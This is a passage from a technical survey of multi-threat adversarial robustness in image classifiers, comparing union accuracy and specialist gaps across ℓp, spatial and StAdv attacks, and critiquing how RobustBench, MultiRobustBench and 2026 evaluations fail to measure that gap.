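Linear classifiers show why the pairs differ. Suppose the full ℓ∞ budget can lower a classifier's score by 5 and the full ℓ1 budget by 4. An attack that uses half of each budget lowers it by 2.5 + 2 = 4.5, which is less than the full ℓ∞ attack. The effect of a blend is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can never exceed the larger one.

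A rotation or translation can have its full effect with only a small part of its budget. If the most damaging place for the strong feature is right next to its original position, the attacker needs only 2 of the 49 positions and can use the rest of the budget for noise. Take an input with a score of 1.1, where the full noise budget removes 1 and the best swap also removes 1. Either attack alone leaves the score at 0.1, but when they are combined, the swap removes 1 and the remaining noise removes 0.96, so the score falls to −0.86 and the classifier is wrong. Tramèr and Boneh used this construction to prove that, on their task, the affine attack is strictly stronger than the union for linear classifiers that give x₀ the largest weight and every other feature a positive weight.

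Blending ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.1 points. This may be because the networks are not quite linear, or because the longer search found perturbations that the separate attacks missed.

A network with a union accuracy of 71.0% would have closed the gap on ℓ∞ and spatial attacks, but it could still fail on many pictures that combine a slight rotation with slightly weaker noise. The system that detects black edges would do especially badly because it would send those pictures to the spatial specialist, which has no robustness to ℓ∞ noise at the full budget and probably little at a reduced one. For ℓp pairs, near-linearity gives some protection against such blends, but a network might close the gap by becoming less linear. For example, Tramèr and Boneh's non-linear classifier for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks does better than chance against the union but not against the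 blend.

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared training schemes for ℓ∞, spatial and combined attacks and found that alternating between the attacks was critical for a good balance. The best scheme still fell short of the specialised models in every setting but one, ℓ∞ noise combined with rotation and translation.

### Bending the picture

Rotation and translation give an attacker only a few numbers to choose. StAdv, a spatial attack from 2018, can move each pixel by its own small amount, slightly warping the picture. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) pairs StAdv with ℓp attacks. It studies how to update a network without retraining it from scratch when the defender learns of new attacks one at a time.

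These are their results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The StAdv specialist comes from a separate set of runs. The E-AT rows use StAdv instead of ℓ1.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 85.9 | 51.4 | 14.9 | – | – |
| StAdv only | 87.1 | 0.1 | 56.2 | – | – |
| AVG from scratch | 86.4 | 30.1 | 54.4 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| MAX from scratch | 82.6 | 45.0 | 53.7 | 40.8 | 10.6 |
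| ℓ∞ only, then 25 epochs of MAX | 82.0 | 44.3 | 57.8 | 42.0 | 9.4 |
| ℓ∞ only, then 10 epochs of E-AT | 82.7 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 39.7 | 11.7 |
| The same, with a regularizer in both stages | 82.9 | 46.4 | 64.1 | 44.5 | 6.9 |

The ℓ∞ specialist's 51.4% is below the StAdv specialist's 56.2%, so ℓ∞ sets the ceiling. The gap with MAX is 10.6 points, more than twice the 4.6 points for the three ℓp norms in Croce and Hein's networks of the same design, although the ℓ∞ specialists were about equally good. The choice of method also matters more for this pair. MAX beats AVG by 12.8 points here and by 2.3 points in Croce and Hein's comparison. However, the two groups used different training recipes. The comparison also holds only for these budgets, because a smaller StAdv budget would presumably narrow the gap.

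Fine-tuning the ℓ∞ specialist on StAdv alone for ten epochs cut its ℓ∞ accuracy from 51.4% to 31.1%. Most of that loss is forgetting, because networks that also kept training on ℓ∞ attacks reached 44% or more. Only the remaining six or seven points could reflect a conflict between the two attack types.

### A penalty on how far the outputs move

The regularizer in the last row of the table is an extra term in the training loss:

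λ · average over i of max over x′ in C(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

Here h(x) is the network's logits for an image x, C(xᵢ) is the set of images an attacker can make from xᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term penalizes the network when an attack moves its logits far from those for the untouched image, whether or not the predicted class changes.

The idea comes from a bound on the difference between one network's losses under two attacks, L₁ and L₂, where L₁ is the larger:

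L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average over i of [ max over C₁(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ + max over C₂(xᵢ) of ‖h(x′) − h(xᵢ)‖₂ ] + D

M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows. In the proof, the two losses for an image differ by at most M times the distance between the logits of its two attacked versions. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of those logits' distances from the original image's logits.

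Both losses in the bound come from the same network, so the bound doesn't limit the multi-threat gap, which is measured between different networks. A network that gives every image the same logits satisfies the bound perfectly but can't tell images apart. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend to comparisons between models.

The regularizer raised union accuracy after E-AT from 39.7% to 44.5%, while the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy barely changed, from 51.4% to 51.5%. The gap between the two therefore shrank by nearly five points, whereas larger networks and extra images mostly raised the accuracy of specialists and multi-threat networks together.

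For ℓ2 with StAdv, the size of the gap depends on which StAdv accuracy is taken as the ceiling. The specialists reached 69.7% against ℓ2 and 56.2% against StAdv, and the regularized network's union accuracy was 55.8%, which is 0.4 points below the StAdv specialist. But the same network withstood StAdv on 65.1% of images, nine points more than that specialist, so 56.2% is evidently not the best the design can do. With 65.1% as the ceiling, the gap is 9.3 points. The network had also lost about ten points of ℓ2 accuracy.

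The StAdv scores should be read with caution. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues used the full AutoAttack for ℓp norms but only a 20-step attack for StAdv. Their regularizer, which penalizes how far outputs move, might make such an attack less effective without making the network more robust. It raised the StAdv score of a network trained only against ℓ2 from 2.1% to 48.2%, which could reflect real transfer, a weak test or some of both. The StAdv results also vary between runs, with two unregularized ℓ∞ specialists scoring 14.9% and 6.3%.

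### The same pair on other images

The gap for ℓ∞ paired with StAdv varies greatly by dataset. The next table compares ℓ∞ specialists with networks trained from scratch with MAX. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On every dataset, some multi-threat networks scored higher against StAdv than the ℓ∞ specialist did against ℓ∞, so the gaps use the specialist's ℓ∞ accuracy as the ceiling.

| Dataset | Network | ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ specialist on StAdv | Union, MAX | Gap |
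|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 51.4 | 14.9 | 40.8 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 27.6 | 9.9 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| ImageNette | ResNet-18 | 56.9 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 0.4 |

On ImageNette, adding StAdv to the training raised ℓ∞ accuracy from 56.9% to 58.0%. The ℓ∞ specialist already classified 61.3% of images correctly under StAdv, so at this budget StAdv adds little to the ℓ∞ threat. Larger images may also contain more evidence that survives both attacks. However, the regularizer raised the specialist's ℓ∞ accuracy to 59.6%, which would make the gap 3.1 points.

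A small gap for one pair of perturbations doesn't imply a small gap for another on the same images. When Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues paired StAdv with ℓ2 on ImageNette, MAX lowered ℓ2 accuracy from 84.0% to 76.9%. On CIFAR-10, adding colour shifts to ℓ∞ and StAdv lowered union accuracy under MAX only from 40.8% to 40.2%. Some pairs involve almost no trade-off. A CIFAR-10 network trained only against StAdv withstood Elastic, another warping attack, on 76.0% of images, compared with 79.5% for the Elastic specialist. A network trained only against Elastic withstood StAdv on just 7.5%.

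The regularizer's benefit also depends on the pair. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNette networks on 144 combinations of a first and a second attack, with and without the regularizer. It raised union accuracy for most combinations, by as much as 8.7 points for StAdv followed by a kaleidoscope-like distortion, but lowered it for some. On CIFAR-100, the regularizer generally did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

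None of these studies tested whether larger networks or more images help some pairs more than others. Tramèr and Boneh used one network design per dataset, and Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues changed the network along with the dataset when they moved to ImageNette. They suggest that defending against more kinds of attack may take more capacity, and propose testing this by adding parameters during fine-tuning.

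## How leaderboards have shaped the argument

The multi-threat gaps so far come from papers whose authors either trained both the specialists and the multi-threat networks or took the specialists from other groups. Public leaderboards cover many more networks, and their records are the most visible sign of progress in the field. But neither the best-known leaderboard, which ranks networks on one perturbation type at a time, nor the main one that covers several types measures the gap.

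### RobustBench and its records

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking that tests every network with AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, it has separate lists for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, ℓ2 attacks at 0.5 and common corruptions such as blur. It has no list for ℓ1 attacks or for a union of attack types.

RobustBench also accepts stronger attacks that researchers design for a particular network, and it ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. A modified version of the leading ℓ∞ network would rank first with its AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but it ranks second because a tailored attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an attack that reused perturbations made for a related network.

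In April 2026, the top ℓ∞ entry on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues, which scored 73.71%. Its dimensions imply about 366 million parameters, and the ranking lists 300 million generated images as its additional training data. The top ℓ2 entry was a WideResNet-70-16 that scored 84.97%, according to a February 2026 copy of the rankings on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) introduced this network, which was trained with additional generated images but no outside photographs.

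These are some of the ℓ∞ entries, in per cent:

| Year | Network | Added images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 44.04 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 57.14 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 65.87 |
| 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million generated | 58.50 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated | 63.38 |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 66.10 |
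| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 73.71 |

The top leaderboard score has risen by almost 30 points since 2018, and larger networks and datasets produced much of the later gain. This progress makes it easy to conclude that scaling up will overcome limits on robustness, including the trade-off between perturbation types.

The ranking supports the first half of this claim more strongly for data than for size. Among networks trained without added images, the best score is 58.09%, for a WideResNet-34-20. A WideResNet-34-10, with a quarter of the parameters, reached 58.04%, and the best WideResNet-70-16 reached only 57.61%. The PreActResNet-18, a variant of the small ResNet-18, beat all three when trained with 100 million generated images. The three entries from 2021, which come from the same paper, suggest that size helps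 when images are plentiful. The networks without added images come from different groups with different methods, so their near-equal scores are weaker evidence that size doesn't matter there.

RobustBench's separate ℓ∞ and ℓ2 leaderboards don't show how well a single network can resist several perturbation types. At the usual budgets, the ℓ∞ specialist's accuracy on ℓ∞ attacks is the upper limit for union accuracy, so a new ℓ∞ record raises that limit without showing how close a multi-threat network can come to it. The leaders of the two lists are also different networks. Wang and colleagues trained one WideResNet-70-16 for ℓ∞, which scores 70.69%, and another for ℓ2, which scores 84.97%, and the rankings don't show how either would score on the other's test. RobustBench also has no list for ℓ1, the norm against which ℓ∞ specialists usually do worst and the one that Tramèr and Boneh's theorem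 pairs with ℓ∞.

### MultiRobustBench

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, built a leaderboard for many attacks at once. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the warping attacks StAdv and Elastic, the colour-shifting attack ReColor, two attacks that alter an image's JPEG encoding, and one limited by LPIPS, a distance meant to match how different two images look to people. They ran each type at 20 strengths, which made 180 attacks per network and 2,880 evaluations in all.

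Raw accuracies against such different attacks are hard to combine, because 30% may be excellent against one and poor against another. The leaderboard therefore divides each by the accuracy of a network trained on that attack alone. For a network h and an attack P, let acc(h, P) be the robust accuracy and acc\*(P) the accuracy of the reference network. The competitiveness ratio (CR) has two versions:

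average CR = 100 × average over P of acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)

worst-case CR = 100 × minimum over P of acc(h, P) / acc\*(P)

Each reference is a ResNet-18 trained directly on the attack in question, with its accuracy averaged over three runs. Suppose the references have accuracies of 50%, 60% and 40% against three attacks, and the network under test has accuracies of 45%, 30% and 2% against the same attacks. The network's accuracies are then 90%, 50% and 5% of the references', so its average CR is about 48 and its worst-case CR is 5.

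The stability constant (SC) measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The difficulty s(P) of an attack is the error rate of the ResNet-18 trained on it, and

SC = maximum of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

where P₁ is an attack the network saw in training, P₂ is any other attack in the test, and their difficulties differ by at most 3 percentage points. Suppose a network trained on P₁ withstands it on 45% of images but withstands P₂ on only 15%. If the reference error rates are 50% and 52%, this pair gives 30/2 = 15. Lower is better. The constant is fragile, though, because a reference error of 50.5% instead of 52% for P₂ would raise it to 60 with no change in the network under test. The MultiRobustBench website advises using it mainly to compare defences trained on the same threats.

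### Good averages and very poor worst cases

The best average CR was 67.76 and the best worst-case CR was 3.30. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that defences had improved on average, but that all of them did worse than random guessing in the worst case. The comparison with guessing is fair because a classifier that calls every CIFAR-10 image a ship is right 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does. Since no reference network can exceed 100% accuracy, that classifier's worst-case CR would be at least 10.

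Different networks also led the two rankings. The top three in the worst-case ranking came fourth, fifth and sixth in the average-case ranking, and had the lowest accuracy on untouched images. The researchers suggest that worst-case robustness and ordinary accuracy may conflict. But all the worst-case scores lie between 0 and 3.30, so every network fails in the worst case and the differences behind this pattern are small.

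The networks did worst against warping attacks. None had an average ratio above 38.48 on Elastic or 50.35 on StAdv across the 20 strengths of each attack. None of the 16 networks had been trained on all nine attack types; their training schemes included ℓ∞ alone, ℓ2 alone, the three ℓp norms together and LPIPS. Their poor worst-case scores therefore mainly show how networks perform against unfamiliar attacks.

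The competitiveness ratio also doesn't measure the multi-threat gap. It combines separate accuracies, so a network that withstands two attacks on different halves of the test set gets the same score as one that withstands both on the same half, although the first has a union accuracy of zero. Its reference is a fixed ResNet-18, so a larger network can look more competitive even if it loses more accuracy relative to its own specialist. After three epochs of E-AT, Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 withstood ℓ∞ attacks on 44.3% of images and their WideResNet-70-16 on 54.3%. If both are compared with their ℓ∞ ResNet-18, which scored 48.1%, the ratios are 92 and 113. But the WideResNet scored 11.3 points below its own ℓ∞ specialist, while the ResNet-18 scored 3.8 points below its own.

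Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues also trained their own networks to study size, training length and data, each on a single threat (LPIPS, ℓ∞ or ℓ2). ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher CRs than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. In the LPIPS networks, longer training raised the average CR but lowered the worst-case CR, which the researchers traced to Elastic attacks. Adding a million generated images raised the average CR to 69.14 and left the worst-case CR about the same. They call 69.14 a record for the leaderboard, but they used attacks that take less compute in these experiments and warn that the scores aren't directly comparable. Because each network trained on only one threat, the results concern how well robustness spreads to new attacks and don't show whether size or data reduces the trade-off when a network trains on several threats.

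The leaderboard shows little sign of having grown since 2023. Its website describes the same nine attacks and 20 strengths, and invites new entries. *Auto-ART* still described it in 2026 as a benchmark of 16 models, though that figure may simply come from the original paper.

### Union records from 2019 to 2024

Neither leaderboard tracks union accuracy at the usual three budgets, so its history has to come from individual papers. These are the main reported results on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

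| Year | Source | Network | Training | Added images | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Tramèr and Boneh | wide residual network | MAX | no | 61.1 |
| 2020 | Maini and colleagues | ResNet-18 | MSD | no | 47.0 |
| 2022 | Croce and Hein | WideResNet-28-10 | MAX | no | 47.4 |
| 2022 | Croce and Hein | WideResNet-70-16 | E-AT, fine-tuned | yes | 51.2 |
| 2024 | Jiang and Singh | WideResNet-70-16 | RAMP, fine-tuned | yes | 53.3 |

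The first row isn't comparable with the later ones because it covers only ℓ∞ and ℓ1, with budgets of 4/255 and about 7.8, while the later papers use about 8/255 and 12. A figure higher than 53.3% may exist, since it would not have appeared in any public ranking.

Stronger testing hides much of the progress. Croce and Hein's APGD attack cut the 2020 network's union accuracy from 47.0% to 41.4%. Measured from there, the rise to 2024 is 11.9 points, almost twice the 6.3 points that the published figures suggest. One way to break it down is to follow a chain of networks that differ in as little as possible:

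| Change | Union | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| MSD network from 2020, retested | 41.4 | – |
| MSD again, with the 2022 training recipe | 43.9 | 2.5 |
| MAX instead of MSD | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 instead of ResNet-18 | 47.4 | 3.4 |
| Added images, and RAMP fine-tuning instead of MAX from scratch | 52.9 | 5.5 |
| WideResNet-70-16 instead of WideResNet-28-10 | 53.3 | 0.4 |

The 5.5-point step combines the effects of data and method, which E-AT results help to separate. A WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch with E-AT and no added images reached 46.4%, and one fine-tuned with E-AT from a specialist trained with added images reached 50.5%, so the images account for roughly 4.1 points. The remaining 1.4 points are the net effect of replacing MAX with RAMP. By this accounting, training method and recipe contributed about 4.0 points, size 3.8 and data 4.1.

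These shares are rough because the networks of the two sizes were trained on different schedules, the data comparison also swaps full training for brief fine-tuning, and the 52.9% comes from a set of results that may contain a copying error. A different chain of comparisons would also give different shares. Still, no single factor explains the rise, and better ways of combining the attacks explain only a small part of it.

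The network behind the 53.3% began as an ℓ∞ specialist with 65.6%, close to the 65.87% scored by the network of the same design that led RobustBench in late 2020. The single-threat ℓ∞ record has since risen 7.8 points to 73.71%. That is 20.4 points above 53.3%, but the two networks differ in size, data and length of training, so the difference isn't a multi-threat gap. It mostly reflects how much more work has gone into the ℓ∞ record.

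### RobustBench networks under other norms

Two papers from 2026 took networks from RobustBench and tested them under several norms. In *Auto-ART*, ten networks trained against ℓ∞ lost an average of 12.3 points when their accuracy was averaged over norms and 23.5 points under their worst norm. The direction is believable, but there are good reasons not to rely on the numbers:

- The abstract describes 23.5 points as the difference between average and worst-case robustness. According to the results section, that difference is 11.2 points, and 23.5 is the drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to the worst norm.
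- Three of the ten networks carry another network's score. For example, the 71.07% listed for a WideResNet-70-16 by Pang and colleagues belongs on RobustBench to a different design by Peng and colleagues. The Pang network has 63.35%.
- The ℓ∞ budgets run up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual one, while the ℓ1 budgets stop at 10. The account of the results doesn't say which budgets the averages cover.
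- The attacks may be weak. The paper names only one ℓ1 attack, and on the largest network its attacks on all norms took 847 seconds, compared with 5,420 for AutoAttack.

*Auto-ART* also reuses the names "competitiveness ratio" and "stability constant" for different quantities, so its scores can't be compared with those of MultiRobustBench. Its competitiveness ratio divides a network's average accuracy across norms by that network's best accuracy on any norm, without using specialists.

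The true losses may well be larger. In stronger and better documented tests, the accuracy of Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 fell 40.4 points, from 48.1% under ℓ∞ attacks to 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, tested 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet networks more carefully, most of them from RobustBench. They used attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's prediction. One search per image gives robust accuracy at every perturbation size, because an image counts as robust at any size below the one found. They ran these attacks for ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values or pixels change.

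They found that rankings depend heavily on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking when the budget varied. Only one of the 20, from Maini and colleagues, had been trained on several ℓp norms. Its ℓ2 curve crosses that of a network from Wang and colleagues, trained only on ℓ∞, at a budget above 0.5, so which of the two is more robust to ℓ2 attacks depends on the budget chosen.

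To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, which compares each network with the best result in the pool on each image. Suppose the smallest harmful perturbations of two images have lengths 1 and 3 for network A, and 2 and 1 for network B. The best results on the two images are 2 and 3, which average 2.5. Network A averages 2 and scores 2/2.5 = 0.8, and B averages 1.5 and scores 0.6. The index compares networks within one norm, so it doesn't measure the multi-threat gap. Its values can also change when someone adds a network to the pool.

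Their results also suggest that standard tests using AutoAttack may overstate ℓ1 robustness slightly more than ℓ∞ robustness. They scored each attack by how closely its curve matched the lowest curve that all their attacks could produce together, with 100% for a perfect match. On the multi-norm network, AutoAttack scored 99.45% for ℓ∞ and 97.61% for ℓ1. Part of the shortfall from 100% could be an artefact, because AutoAttack runs at one budget at a time and the researchers drew straight lines between ten tested budgets.

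### Lack of transfer is not a trade-off

Falls like those in *Auto-ART* show that robustness to one norm may not transfer to another, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of a trade-off. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks has not been trained to resist ℓ1 attacks, so its failure against them doesn't show that the two kinds of robustness conflict. In a trade-off, the network would have to lose some ℓ∞ robustness to become robust to ℓ1 attacks as well.

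When Croce and Hein fine-tuned their ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 with E-AT, its ℓ1 robustness rose by 41 points and its ℓ∞ robustness fell by 3.8 points. The model had lacked those 41 points because its robustness to ℓ∞ attacks had not transferred to ℓ1 attacks, so only the 3.8-point loss could reflect a trade-off.

Good transfer doesn't rule out a trade-off either, so a leaderboard of single-threat networks can't settle the question, however many norms it tests.

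### What a leaderboard would have to report

A leaderboard that bears on the question would list each multi-threat network together with its specialists, one for each threat, all with the same design, images and number of training steps. It would use the same rule to choose every checkpoint and the same attacks to test every network. It could then rank networks by their gap from the specialists as well as by union accuracy. Union accuracy is 53.3% for the RAMP WideResNet-70-16, 47.4% for the MAX WideResNet-28-10 and 44.0% for the MAX ResNet-18, but their gaps from the ℓ∞ specialist are 12.3, 4.6 and 4.1 points, so ranking by smallest gap reverses the order. With matched specialists, readers could see whether the RAMP network's large gap comes from its size or from its three epochs of multi-threat training.

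Entries that vary in model size and amount of training data would show whether the gap shrinks as either increases, and repeated runs would show which differences are larger than chance would produce. When a stronger attack appears, the maintainers would have to retest both the old entries and the specialists, or the change in testing would look like a change in the gap.

It would also help to publish the size of the smallest harmful perturbation found for each image in each norm, which the method of Scionis and colleagues already produces. An image counts towards the union only if all of these sizes exceed their budgets. For example, an image with sizes of 10/255 in ℓ∞, 0.9 in ℓ2 and 11 in ℓ1 fails at the usual budgets because of the ℓ1 attack, but passes if the ℓ1 budget is 10. With these sizes for each network and its specialists, anyone could compute the gap at any combination of budgets,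 including those used in later papers.
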